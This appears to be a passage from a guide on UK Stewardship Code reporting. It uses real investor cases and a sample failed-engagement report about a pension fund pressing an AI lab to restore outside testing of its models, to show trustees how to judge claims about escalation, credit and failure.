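Some plans list steps that the investor has no right to take. In 2025, PRI asked asset owners what escalation steps their policies include for dealing with managers. Of those that answered, 80% listed engagement, 56% a watch list, 50% a halt to new money and 49% ending the contract. A limited partner normally can't end its contract with a venture fund by itself, so a policy written for ordinary managers would overstate the pension fund's power over the £40 million. Trustees can check each step by asking staff to show them the clause or share right that allows it.

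It is harder to tell when an investor has claimed credit for a change the company had already planned. ClearBridge, an asset manager, wanted the toll-road company Atlas Arteria to appoint a chief executive who was independent of its largest shareholder. According to ClearBridge's account, which the FRC reproduces, the company confirmed at their first meeting that it would. When it did, ClearBridge recorded that the company had "delivered on our objective". ClearBridge's pressure may have helped, since a formal agreement protecting the new chief executive's independence followed. But readers can't tell what would have happened without that pressure.

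Legal and General was more careful in what it claimed about Apple in the same collection. It backed a 2024 resolution asking for a report on Apple's use of AI. The resolution won 37.5% of the vote, and Apple published its AI principles some months later. Legal and General reported the order of events without claiming to have caused the change, and said the principles fell short of what it wanted on risk management. The invented fund can guard against claiming too much by saving a copy of everything the labs have announced by 12 January.

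Trustees should also compare this year's report with last year's. In 2022 the FRC found that some signatories had promised updates on an engagement and then failed to give them. Other reports described policies at length without showing that anyone had applied them.

Board oversight doesn't prove much either. Anstee-Parry, in *Investment managers hold steady on responsible investment despite ESG scrutiny*, reports that 93% of managers in LCP's later survey had board-level oversight of stewardship and ESG, but only 27% made training compulsory for board members. Staff time is a better test. In a Glass Lewis survey (2026), 41% of investors said they would focus on a credible escalation strategy to make stewardship more effective, yet 67% considered their resources adequate and planned no increase. The invented fund's calendar has a task every month, so trustees should ask who will do the work.

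#### How much the FRC's approval proves

The FRC's approval was a weaker sign of a good report in 2026 than it had once been. In the first round under the 2020 Code, the FRC accepted 125 of 189 reports, by its own account (reproduced in Then Do Better, *Financial Reporting Council (FRC) on effective stewardship reporting*). By July 2026, 191 organisations had met the requirements of the new Code (Umesh, 2026, *FRC publishes latest UK Stewardship Code signatories list*). But existing signatories could not lose their place that year over a poor report, so a trustee can't infer much from a name on the list.

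In its first review of reports under the new Code, the FRC (2026) praised the case studies on engagement but wanted more on how signatories oversee outside managers. The FRC (2021) had made a similar complaint about oversight of service providers. Trustees of the invented fund should therefore look hardest at what its report says about the venture manager. About 70% of the 2026 reports were shorter than the previous year's, which makes them easier to read, but trustees should check that accounts of failures were not cut.

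### Reporting a failed engagement

The FRC accepts that an outcome need not be a success, and that readers can learn as much from an engagement that made no progress. It suggests that a report on escalation explain what the investor tried first, why that didn't work, and why the investor chose the next step.

Castlefield, a British asset manager, did much of this in an account of a smaller company whose board kept shrinking and becoming less independent. Castlefield pressed the company for several years, during which the company added a director from a business it had bought. That director owned a large number of shares and so was not independent either. Castlefield gave up and made what it called the "rare decision" to sell. In the account, which the FRC chose as an example, Castlefield admits the failure and explains the reasons clearly. But it does not name the company or give any deadlines,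 so a reader can't judge whether it should have acted sooner.

An investor may have good reason not to name an investment while talks continue. In 2023, RBC Wealth Management reported on one troubled investment without naming it, then identified it as Hipgnosis Songs Fund a year later, when the engagement was over.

Suppose the invented fund gets nowhere with the listed lab. In early 2028 its report on the previous year might read:

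> In January 2027 we asked the lab to restore outside testing of its models, or to explain by 26 February why it would not. It sent us its new policy, which gave no reason. We stopped buying the shares on 1 March and wrote to the chair, who did not reply. In May we voted against a director. We estimate that 31% of independent votes went the same way, but the founders' votes kept the director in place. The lab released its next model in July without an outside test, so we did not achieve our objective. The lab published a summary of its internal tests in September, but it had announced this before we first wrote, so we claim no credit. We did not approach other shareholders until September, and should have done so before the May vote. In December we filed a resolution for the 2028 meeting. We have kept our £60 million holding so that we can vote on it, and will decide by the end of June whether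 to sell.

Readers can check all of this against public records or the fund's own letters except the 31%, which relies on the fund's estimate of how the founders voted. Professional Pensions' *Pension schemes form working group to tackle dual-class share disclosure* (2026) reported that pension funds and other investors formed a working group in June 2026 to write guidance on how companies with unequal voting rights should publish separate vote results. Until companies publish them, the fund should include its calculation with the estimate.

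In 2022, the FRC classed asset owners with more than £15 billion as large and expected the largest organisations to give the most examples. The fund should therefore report on the venture manager and the cloud companies as well. If the manager signed the side letter but never sent the lab the question, the fund should also report that and say what it will do when the manager next asks for money.
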